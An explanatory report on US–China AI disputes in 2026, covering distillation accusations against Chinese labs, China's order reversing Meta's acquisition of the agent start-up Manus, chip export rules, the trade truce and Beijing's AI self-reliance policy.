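# US–China AI tensions around the Manus block and the May 2026 Trump–Xi summit

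## What happened between the United States and China over AI in April and May 2026?

The United States and China clashed over artificial intelligence (AI) twice within five days in late April 2026. On 23 April the White House said that organisations based mainly in China were copying the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale, and Beijing rejected the charge the next day. On 27 April China's economic planning agency banned the foreign takeover of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that the American company Meta had bought. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. On 13 May President Donald Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit with President Xi Jinping that was meant to steady relations.

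Both disputes had begun months earlier. Chinese officials had been looking into the Manus sale since January, and American AI companies had publicly complained of Chinese copying in February. The two countries also had a longer-running dispute over computer chips, and their trade truce was due to expire in November 2026.

### The governments and the companies

The American accusation came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose director, Michael Kratsios, is Trump's chief adviser on science and technology. OSTP sets out policy for other agencies, but the main agencies with the power to hurt a foreign company commercially are the Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need an export licence.

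China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks and that issued the Manus ban. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers China's export controls and speaks for the country in trade disputes. In January it warned that technology exports, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions must comply with Chinese law, as Chan, Leung and Chan reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The foreign ministry answers accusations from abroad at its press briefings, and one of its spokesmen, Guo Jiakun, replied to Kratsios.

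Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. The start-up and most of its staff were based in Singapore, but it grew out of companies registered in Beijing. According to Chan and colleagues, its AI agent can code an app, do market research or prepare a quarterly budget.

The copying dispute involved different companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Customers send in questions and get answers back, while the model itself stays on the company's computers. A competitor can still train another model on those answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, Defense One (2026) reported. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to members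 of Congress that month. Google has also disclosed attempts to extract its models' abilities, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). DeepSeek was already the best known of the three Chinese companies because in 2025 it had shaken American stock markets with a cheap model that could compete with the leading American ones.

### How the United States controls exports of AI chips

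Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the best come from American designers, above all Nvidia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of those goods, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on why the item is controlled and where it is going. For advanced AI chips going to China, the bureau long reviewed licence applications with a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them. Some rules also cover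 chips made abroad in factories that use American technology, software or equipment.

US export limits on AI chips date from October 2022, and Nvidia has designed around them more than once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company made a China-only chip, the H800, that met the limits by exchanging data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek trained on the H800, which Washington later restricted as well, and Nvidia then released a weaker chip, the H20. Defenders of the controls want to slow China's progress in technology with military uses. Critics answer that cutting China off from American chips will only make it build its own sooner, and that selling to it keeps its companies dependent on American suppliers.

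Trump moved some way towards the critics. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the government received a 25% cut, but he did not say what the 25% would be taken from. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to that class. Under its strict conditions, shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Because of the testing rule, chips made in Taiwan pass through American customs, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. The change had not led to any sales by the time of the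 summit because, as Terzer wrote in *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* (2026), Chinese buyers had paused their orders on guidance from Beijing.

Washington has since tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is equivalent to about 570 of the most powerful chips that the January rule allows.

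### The trade truce of October 2025

Trump and Xi struck the truce in Busan, South Korea, after a year in which tariffs between the two countries had at times reached 145%. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China suspended the export controls it had announced on 9 October on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. It also agreed to suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025, to lift or suspend its blacklisting of certain American companies, and to drop its investigations of American chip firms. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and kept a further increase on hold until 10 November 2026. It also suspended for one year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions from companies on the Entity List to their affiliates.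 This was a significant concession because the list covers only the parts of a company that it names, and Chinese firms had restructured to avoid it. The deal did not cover the limits on AI chips.

When the two governments clashed in April, each still had suspended measures that could return in November. The American side of the truce had become less secure in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Washington then began rebuilding them under other statutes. Huld (2026) noted in *The Xi-Trump Summit* that the May summit did not change the expiry date. The two sides did not agree on an extension until September, and then for only two months. In November each side renewed its suspensions, including the American suspension of the rule on affiliates, according to Ma (2026) in *China extends pause on US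 tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027.

### How far Chinese models were behind

In April 2026, American sources disagreed about whether China still trailed the United States in AI. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar said that China had turned to theft "because it is behind us in the race for AI". Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI had just reported that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had "effectively closed". O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) quotes the Stanford finding and supports it with the example of Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding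 tool Cursor, which had recently acknowledged building its latest product on a model from Moonshot.

Both answers can be partly right. A performance score doesn't show how a company built its model, so a narrow gap is compatible with the copying that Washington alleged. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem as capable as American ones and cost far less to make. A comparison of released models also leaves out whatever companies have built but not released.

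### The order of events

| Date (2026) | Event | What the public record rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract the abilities of American AI models | Official act |
| 23 April | OSTP issues the memorandum NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" | Official act |
| 24 April | China's foreign ministry calls the American claims groundless and a smear | Official statement |
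| 24 April | The State Department tells its diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese distillation | Press report of an unpublished cable |
| 24 April | Chinese regulators are said to have told AI companies to refuse American capital unless they have approval | Press report from unnamed people |
| 27 April | The NDRC prohibits the foreign acquisition of Manus and tells the parties to withdraw | Official act |
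| 29 April | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gives a speech on AI self-reliance | Official speech |
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing and meets Xi | Official visit |

The report on the State Department cable is better sourced than the one on China's plan to curb US investment in its tech companies. Reuters had the cable itself, and Satter (2026) quotes its stated purpose, which included laying the groundwork for "potential follow-up and outreach by the U.S. government". The investment report comes from Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter and named Moonshot among the companies that had received the guidance. Reuters said in *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately verify the account. It later corrected its own summary because regulators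 had "decided on" limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but had not yet "told" the company. No Chinese official confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

These acts were official but modest. The House committee's vote was unanimous, but the bill still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate and the president's signature to become law. So did the MATCH Act, a companion measure from the same session that would limit China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) presents it as a way to stop China from making such chips for years. NSTM-4 named no Chinese company and imposed no penalty.

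Each government was mostly acting on its own grievance, and the approaching summit brought the two up at the same time. The sequence of events makes the Manus order look like Beijing's reply to the White House, but the longer record fits that reading poorly. Members of Congress introduced the model-theft bill on 15 April, before any of the Chinese moves in the table, and the Manus inquiry was more than three months old when NSTM-4 appeared. Bloomberg's sources dated the guidance on American capital to "recent weeks" and tied it to Meta's purchase of Manus, without mentioning distillation.

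The US government accused Chinese companies of copying the capabilities of American AI models by using false accounts to ask them enormous numbers of questions, then training their own models on the answers. The American companies still had their models, but they risked losing the lead they had spent so much to build.

Beijing's complaint is less clear, because the NDRC's one-line statement gave no reasons. Analysts thought Beijing objected to losing a company, its people and its technology through a sale. Manus had moved to Singapore, and Meta had promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Those promises made the deal simpler for Meta, but to officials who regard AI talent as a national asset, they meant that China was losing that asset.

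## Why did China order Meta to give up Manus?

Most lawyers say, much as Zhou does in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), that China gave the order because its officials still considered Manus a Chinese business after it moved to Singapore. The order was still unusual, because the deal had already closed and neither Meta nor the company it bought was registered in China.

### How Manus moved from China to Singapore

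Manus's agent plans the steps of a task and calls on the software tools it needs. The company does not build its own language model, and its agent runs on existing Western models, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta was therefore buying software that steers a model through a long task, and the people who knew how to improve it.

The founder, Xiao Hong, had been running software companies since about 2015, when he started one in Wuhan. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, gives the fullest history of what followed. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology opened in April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of Manus. Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. followed in Singapore around 2023. The Singapore company was older than the product, but the core team stayed in China until mid-2025,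 and Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company early that year.

Manus released the agent to invited users in March 2025. Admirers called it a "second DeepSeek moment", according to The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal That Goes to the Heart*, and Chinese state media also praised it. Within weeks the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark, and a Benchmark partner joined its board.

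Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from making some investments in Chinese AI companies and required them to report others. According to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026), the Treasury raised questions about Benchmark's investment in Manus, and the company left for Singapore almost immediately afterwards. It shut its Chinese offices in July. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and it reported annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

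Hundreds of Chinese companies had gone to Singapore before Manus. Some wanted a base for selling abroad, and others hoped to play down their origins, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". The city offers access to American capital and some distance from both governments. Crellin writes that Manus's move got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms as well as Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

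Semafor also mentions reports that Beijing had approved the move. If it had, officials probably objected to the sale rather than the move. The sale came less than six months later. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Semafor that anyone in the business would have known the risk of "incurring Beijing's wrath".

### The sale and the Chinese inquiry

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would keep operating from Singapore. Neither company disclosed a price. *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin, put it at around $2 billion, while some other press estimates ran to $2.5 billion. The sale seems to have closed on the day of the announcement, since Manus later gave 29 December as the date of Meta's acquisition. Chinese officials who learned of the deal from the news were therefore too late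 to block it and could only reverse it.

Ten days later He Yadong, a spokesman for MOFCOM, announced a review. Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) reported that the ministry would check the deal against the rules on export control, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment.

These rules mostly concern how Manus left China. Chambers explains that if the Beijing company had contributed money, technology or intellectual property to the Singapore company, it might have needed to follow China's outbound investment procedures. Sending code or know-how to Singapore could also have required an export licence if the technology was on China's control list. The ministry said it would assess compliance with these laws but never announced that anyone had broken them.

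In March, officials called the founders, Xiao and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report, based on unnamed people, that Quartz (2026) relayed. Chambers follows the Wall Street Journal's account, in which officials advised the two men not to travel but did not impose a formal exit ban. With their company under investigation, the founders may have seen little difference between the two. The foreign ministry and MOFCOM each said that they were not aware of the matter.

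### The order and its legal basis

The order of 27 April came from a different body, the NDRC's security-review office, and rested on a different law. According to Xinhua's English-language report, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the office decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. Zhao (2026) reported in *China's Foreign Ministry replies on Manus case* that the ministry's spokesman, asked about the order the next day, referred reporters to the "competent Chinese authorities".

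The office works under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment (China's Ministry of Commerce, *外商投资安全审查办法*, 2020), in force since January 2021. Article 2 defines foreign investment as investment that a foreign investor makes "directly or indirectly" within China, including buying shares or assets of a Chinese enterprise. Article 4 requires the parties to file beforehand if the investor will gain control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important information technology, internet services or "key technologies". An investor has control if it owns at least half of the shares or can otherwise strongly influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

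The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and the office can extend the last one. The office can then clear the investment, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If it prohibits an investment that has already been made, Article 12 requires the investor to dispose of the shares or assets within a set time and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The decision is final under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, so a company can neither ask for an administrative review nor challenge it in court.

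Meta plainly gained control of Manus, and few lawyers doubt that AI agents can count as important information technology. It is less clear that Meta's investment was "within China". A foreigner clearly makes an "indirect" investment there by buying a holding company in, say, the Cayman Islands that owns a Chinese company. But according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company before the sale. That makes it hard to say which Chinese enterprise Meta bought.

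Lawyers try to fill this gap by pointing to the word "project". O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that the office banned the acquisition of a project rather than a particular legal entity. On Chambers's reading, the product, technology and team stayed the same while the companies around them changed, so officials could treat the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous project. Chambers argues that the work in Beijing gave China a legal basis to act and the sale prompted officials to use it. This reconstruction is plausible, but Chambers concedes that the decision does not identify the precise legal link between Manus's Chinese past and an investment "within China".

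| Point | What the office published | What lawyers infer |
|---|---|---|
| What it prohibited | Foreign acquisition of the Manus "project"; Meta goes unnamed | Officials looked past the Singapore company to the product and the team (O'Melveny, Chambers) |
| Law | "Laws and regulations", with no article cited | The 2021 Measures, because the office that runs them made the decision |
| Connection with China | Nothing | Early development in Beijing, Chinese founders and engineers (Morgan Lewis, Chambers) |
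| Danger to national security | Nothing | Loss of technology, data and talent to an American competitor (Zhou) |

The case began under export and outbound-investment law but ended under this one, partly because China's export-control list was a poor fit. Morgan Lewis finds no entry on the list for AI agents, large language models or generative AI. Chambers notes that the closest entry covers speech technology and AI interfaces only if they are specifically designed for Chinese and China's minority languages. Zhou, however, thinks that Manus's algorithms and system architecture may have needed approval before they went abroad.

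The other reason is that the laws give officials different powers. Export controls can stop a transfer of technology, but they don't let regulators unwind a purchase. Competition law does, and O'Melveny cites press reports that officials considered using it. They would then have needed evidence of harm to competition, and the regulator would have had to publish its reasoning, neither of which the security review required.

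### The case for the order and the case against it

Zhou defends the order by arguing that substance should count for more than form. Chinese engineers created most of what made Manus valuable while working in China, and the company's relocation didn't change that. Morgan Lewis adds that the Chinese state pays for much of the research and training that such companies use. A founder who builds a product with that help and then sells it abroad also transfers the public investment behind it.

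The argument from precedent is stronger because it holds even if Manus had no secrets worth protecting. If moving to Singapore had put the company beyond review, other founders could have done the same, and the rules would have applied only to those who had not planned ahead. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives a narrower version of this argument. It relays the view that the risk lay in selling all of Manus to foreigners, while its title implies that AI companies may still go abroad.

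Supporters can also point out that the United States treated ByteDance as Chinese, even though its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, and forced it to give up control of TikTok's American business. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, similarly told Chan and colleagues that the Manus ban "mirrors U.S. export controls, entity lists, and investment curbs on China".

The comparison with TikTok only partly holds. When Washington acted, TikTok had about 170 million American users and a business in the United States, whereas Manus had closed its Chinese offices and Meta had promised that Manus would stop serving China. The arguments about technology and data are even weaker. The agent ran on Western models, and Zhou relies on unspecified reports for the claim that Manus depended on large amounts of Chinese data.

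Meta responded that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", although the office had just decided the case. Jason Jia, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, told Caixin that the order was a typical case of extraterritorial jurisdiction, since both parties were overseas companies. He thought its main purpose was to deter others.

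The most serious objection is that China hasn't published its reasons. In the TikTok case, a congressional committee set out its grounds in a report, ByteDance sued, and the Supreme Court explained why it upheld the law. Meta got no comparable public hearing. Other founders also can't tell how much of a connection with China would bring a sale under review, or whether a founder's passport, the place where engineers wrote the first version, or a leftover stake in a Beijing company would be enough. When the Measures came out in 2020, the two ministries behind them promised to review investments precisely and to avoid stretching the concept of security too far, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules* (2020). Without published reasons, nobody can check whether the order kept that promise.

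Chambers replies that longer talks probably preceded the bare notice. The Measures let companies consult the office before filing, explain themselves, change the deal or accept conditions, so a ban usually means that talks have failed. This may well be what happened between January and April, but it is a guess based on how the procedure normally works. Chambers admits that the decision doesn't show whether any talks took place.

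The order is fairly easy to defend as policy but much harder to defend as an application of the Measures, because the office did not explain how the deal met the only condition really in doubt, that the investment be within China.

### Singapore's response and China's leverage

Singapore showed little interest in defending the deal. In February the trade minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament that the competition authority was not reviewing it and that acquisitions were a common way for start-ups and their investors to cash out (Gan, *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition*, 2026). After the order the government kept quiet until July, when another minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's intervention had broken no local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States (Caixin, *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate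 Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal*, 2026).

In August, Gan stated the legal principle in his *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026), which did not mention Manus. He wrote that a state may pass laws about conduct abroad, but that it breaches Singapore's sovereignty if it enforces them on Singapore's territory without consent.

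China could put pressure on both Meta and Manus's founders. Xiao and Ji were reportedly in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year there from advertising. Morgan Lewis argues that how enforceable such an order is depends on the strength of the parties' remaining ties to China, including the buyer's sales and suppliers and the founders' families. Pekingnology noted when the Measures appeared that they carry no fine, so these ties were probably the main pressure to comply. A buyer and founders without them might have refused. By early May, Meta was already preparing to give up Manus, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Semafor.

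Some Singaporeans were not sorry to see the sale fail. The opposition politician Andre Low had complained in parliament that Manus had used the city's business environment opportunistically and was now abandoning it. A business-school academic interviewed by the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao for *Manus案为“新加坡洗白”敲警钟* (陈, 2026) thought that Singapore would have gained little technology if the deal had stood, because Meta would have taken the intellectual property and probably moved the team to California.

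### How Meta gave Manus back

Meta and Manus took about four months to separate after the order. At the start of June, Meta cut Manus and its staff off from Meta's internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo, first seen by Bloomberg, in which Meta told staff to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems and not start new ones.

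Someone also had to buy the company, and the founders first tried to raise $1 billion. By 19 June, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), early investors planned to pay $2 billion. They included Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat, and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

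On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. Some users' data created on or after 29 December, the day of Meta's purchase, would be deleted on 23 and 24 August, and they had until then to back it up. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reports, citing people close to the company, that the former shareholders had bought the shares back for $2 billion. If both prices are right, Meta recovered roughly what it had paid. Manus resumed independent operation on 1 September under Xiao, Ji and their colleague Zhang Tao, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

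Few details about Manus's finances since then are public. In October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) described the company as once again competing with China's other agent makers. The $500 million in the headline is a quarter of the buyback price, so it looks like new capital for the business.

Shares and money went back, and a company can close an account or delete a file, but engineers can't return what they learned from seeing how colleagues solved problems. Former Manus employees had worked inside Meta's Singapore office, and the two companies had shared systems for five months. The projects that Meta's staff had started on Manus also moved to Meta's systems, so Meta kept the results. Chambers doubts that companies can ever delete shared data completely, and the August deletion covered users' data, not know-how.

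Manus's ownership also differs from what it was before the sale to Meta. Press reports have not named Benchmark, whose investment prompted the move to Singapore, among the buyers. If Benchmark stayed out, Manus now has more Chinese owners than it did before the sale.

Whether the order succeeded therefore depends on what Chinese officials wanted. If they wanted to prevent Americans from learning how Manus's software worked, the order came too late. If they mainly wanted to keep a promising company and its founders, and to stop others from following, they got most of what they wanted.

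### What founders and investors learned

The order quickly affected other start-ups, but not always in the way Beijing wanted. Within about a week, Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering whether to dismantle their overseas holding structures, according to a report by The Information cited by Semafor. MiroMind, founded by the technology entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, instead stopped its services in China and moved some staff to Singapore to divide its operations, South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

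Investors face a harder problem because the two governments' demands now conflict. American funds that back founders from China often insist that key staff leave the country. They may also want the company to block Chinese users, remove its Chinese-language pages and stop taking Chinese payments. Morgan Lewis explains that each step makes the investment safer under American rules but more suspicious to Chinese officials, who may see a plan to move technology out of China. The Manus order adds a second risk. It shows that China can still exercise power over a company that has left, which gives the US Treasury grounds to treat that company as Chinese. Morgan Lewis cites no case in which the Treasury has reasoned this way, but a fund has to account for that possibility before it invests.

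Small shareholders are at risk too. Under the Measures, an investor can have control without a majority stake if it strongly influences a company's staff or technology, and a venture fund with a board seat may come close to having that influence. Such a fund could lose its chance to sell even if it had no say in the sale that alarmed the regulators.

The route through Singapore is still open. Founders who need foreign capital have "not much of an alternative", the adviser Matthias Hendrichs said in the Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?*. He advised them to leave China earlier, before their company is successful enough to attract attention.

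## What did Chinese officials mean by AI self-reliance, and how did they act on it?

Chinese officials used "self-reliance" to mean that China should be able to keep developing AI even if the United States cut off its access to American chips, models or money. They still wanted to sell technology to other countries and work with them on research and rules. During 2026 they acted on this mostly by limiting American investment in Chinese AI companies and by keeping out American chips that Washington had agreed to sell. Keeping out the chips probably did China more harm, because its AI companies badly needed them.

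### Ding Xuexiang's speech in Fuzhou

Two days after the NDRC banned the Manus deal, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the keynote speech at the Digital China Summit, an annual government conference in Fuzhou. Ding belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The summit's programme lists the NDRC among the hosts. A vice premier had also spoken there in each of the two previous years, so the date is weak evidence that Ding was replying to Washington.

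Ding said China should rely on its own innovation in AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). He said practical uses should drive development, so that AI spreads through ordinary industry, and that companies along the AI supply chain should work together more closely. He also called for open cooperation with other countries, including on computing power, data and talent, and said AI should stay safe and under human control.

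Foreign coverage concentrated on one sentence from the first point. In the milder official English summary, China's AI industry should go its own way so that it can resist "any external pressure or attempts at suppression". *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, translates the government's Chinese account more sharply: independent innovation gives China's AI the confidence to "withstand any containment or suppression". Chinese officials use "containment" for what they see as an American strategy of holding their country back, whereas "external pressure" could come from anyone. Neither version names the United States. Trivium's translation also includes a call for "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies", which the English summary leaves out. The phrase "at all costs" in Trivium's title is its own wording.

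Xi had made most of Ding's points a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that China must insist on 自立自强, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translates as "self-reliance and self-improvement". CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which sets the Chinese and English texts side by side, contains all five of Ding's themes. Xi was more specific than Ding about the technology. He wanted China to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software and to build a system of AI hardware and software that was 自主可控, "autonomous" and "controllable". He also admitted to "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. The published account of his remarks has nothing like Ding's line about containment, the part of the 2026 speech that sounds most like an answer to Washington.

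Vice premiers had delivered milder versions of this message at the same event before. In 2025, Zhang Guoqing called for more independent innovation in digital technology (Fujian Provincial Government, 2025). In 2024, Ding spoke about innovation as a guide for the digital economy (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier highlights high-quality development of digital economy*, 2024).

Chinese officials could combine self-reliance with open cooperation because they worried about needing an American company's product, but much less about other countries needing China's. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years and gave 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning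 tool. Before the conference, 29 countries had signed an agreement with China to set up an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. China would be the supplier in most of this cooperation.

### American money in Chinese AI companies

The NDRC and other agencies had been telling several private technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to turn down American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it, according to Bloomberg Law. For ByteDance, regulators had decided on a different limit, according to Reuters. They did not want the company to approve secondary sales of its shares to Americans without the government's consent. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells to someone else and the company receives nothing, so this limit concerned who owns ByteDance and had little to do with how it pays for its computers.

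Bloomberg's sources said that regulators wanted to stop Americans from gaining stakes in technology that matters to national security. Manus was a recent example of what could follow from such a stake, since it had taken money from Benchmark and then sold itself to Meta. If officials wanted to prevent another such sale, refusing the initial American investment was simpler than reversing an acquisition afterwards.

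The April guidance on money coming into China appears to have stayed unwritten. The main written rules that Beijing issued later in 2026 cover what leaves the country. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) describes regulations, in force since 1 June, that let the authorities review overseas investments and transfers on national-security grounds. They also cover services, such as sending technical experts abroad or training people there. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thinks they are aimed primarily at Chinese companies and investors. The regulations would probably have given officials a firmer basis than the older rules did for stopping Manus's engineers from moving to Singapore.

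In October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI, and took comments until 15 November. Lawyers had found no entry for AI agents or large language models on the list that applied to Manus, and the draft would fill that gap. According to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026), the draft would ban the export of some core technologies, such as large models trained on sensitive national data and agents built for national defence. Companies could still export most of the listed technologies with few restrictions. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that export control does not usually mean an export ban.

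The US Treasury was already restricting much of the same investment through rules on American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. According to The Straits Times' *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026), the Treasury proposed on 22 October 2026 to add biotechnology and widen the limits on high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies", as quoted in Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026).

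| | American limits | Chinese guidance of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Published Treasury rules | Private instructions, known from unnamed people |
| Who must obey | American investors | Chinese companies |
| What happens to a deal | Some are banned, others need a report to the Treasury | The company refuses unless the government approves |
| Main fear | American money will help China develop sensitive technology | Americans will gain stakes in sensitive Chinese technology |

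An American fund that wanted to invest in Moonshot might therefore need to satisfy the Treasury first, and Moonshot might then have to ask the NDRC for approval. Both governments' fears could be justified, because investment does help a laboratory buy computers, which worried Washington, and it also gives the investor a claim on what the laboratory builds, which worried Beijing.

China's commerce ministry nevertheless called the American proposal discriminatory, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and reserved the right to take countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). In China Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026), market watchers and business leaders said the curbs would not make China's market less appealing. These complaints are hard to reconcile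 with the April guidance, in which Chinese regulators told leading companies to refuse such investment.

Beijing can reasonably point out that many governments decide which foreigners may own sensitive companies at home, while fewer tell their own citizens what they may not buy abroad. But the United States screens foreign owners through an interagency body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which works under a published law. A Chinese founder who receives a private instruction has no text to check it against, and so can't tell whether it covers an American pension fund that invests through a Chinese venture firm. This matters in practice because American pension funds and endowments have been major backers of venture funds focused on China.

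### The H200 chips that Beijing kept out

Beijing was the main obstacle to Chinese companies buying the H200. Washington cleared the chip in January 2026 under a new licence policy that set conditions on volume, testing and remote use, and later approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing never announced a ban, but it told companies to hold back, and they did so for months.

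Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia restarted production in March after Chinese customers placed orders, and Tencent signalled that it would buy. Yet in April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. The state newspaper Global Times blamed Nvidia's terms, which required customers to pay in advance with no refund even though American policy could change at any time. Those terms did make buying risky, but they do not explain why the orders paused on official guidance. Trivium links the missing imports to the policy that Ding described in Fuzhou.

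Chinese officials seem to have disagreed about buying Nvidia's H200 chips. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a debate over whether the purchases would deepen China's dependence. "Development boosters" wanted computing power for AI companies, while "security hawks" would accept American chips only as a stopgap. Lee suggested watching actual shipments to see which camp was winning. Aidan Powers-Riggs, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, added that the H200 is made in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and that relying on factories there would remind Chinese leaders how important the island has become.

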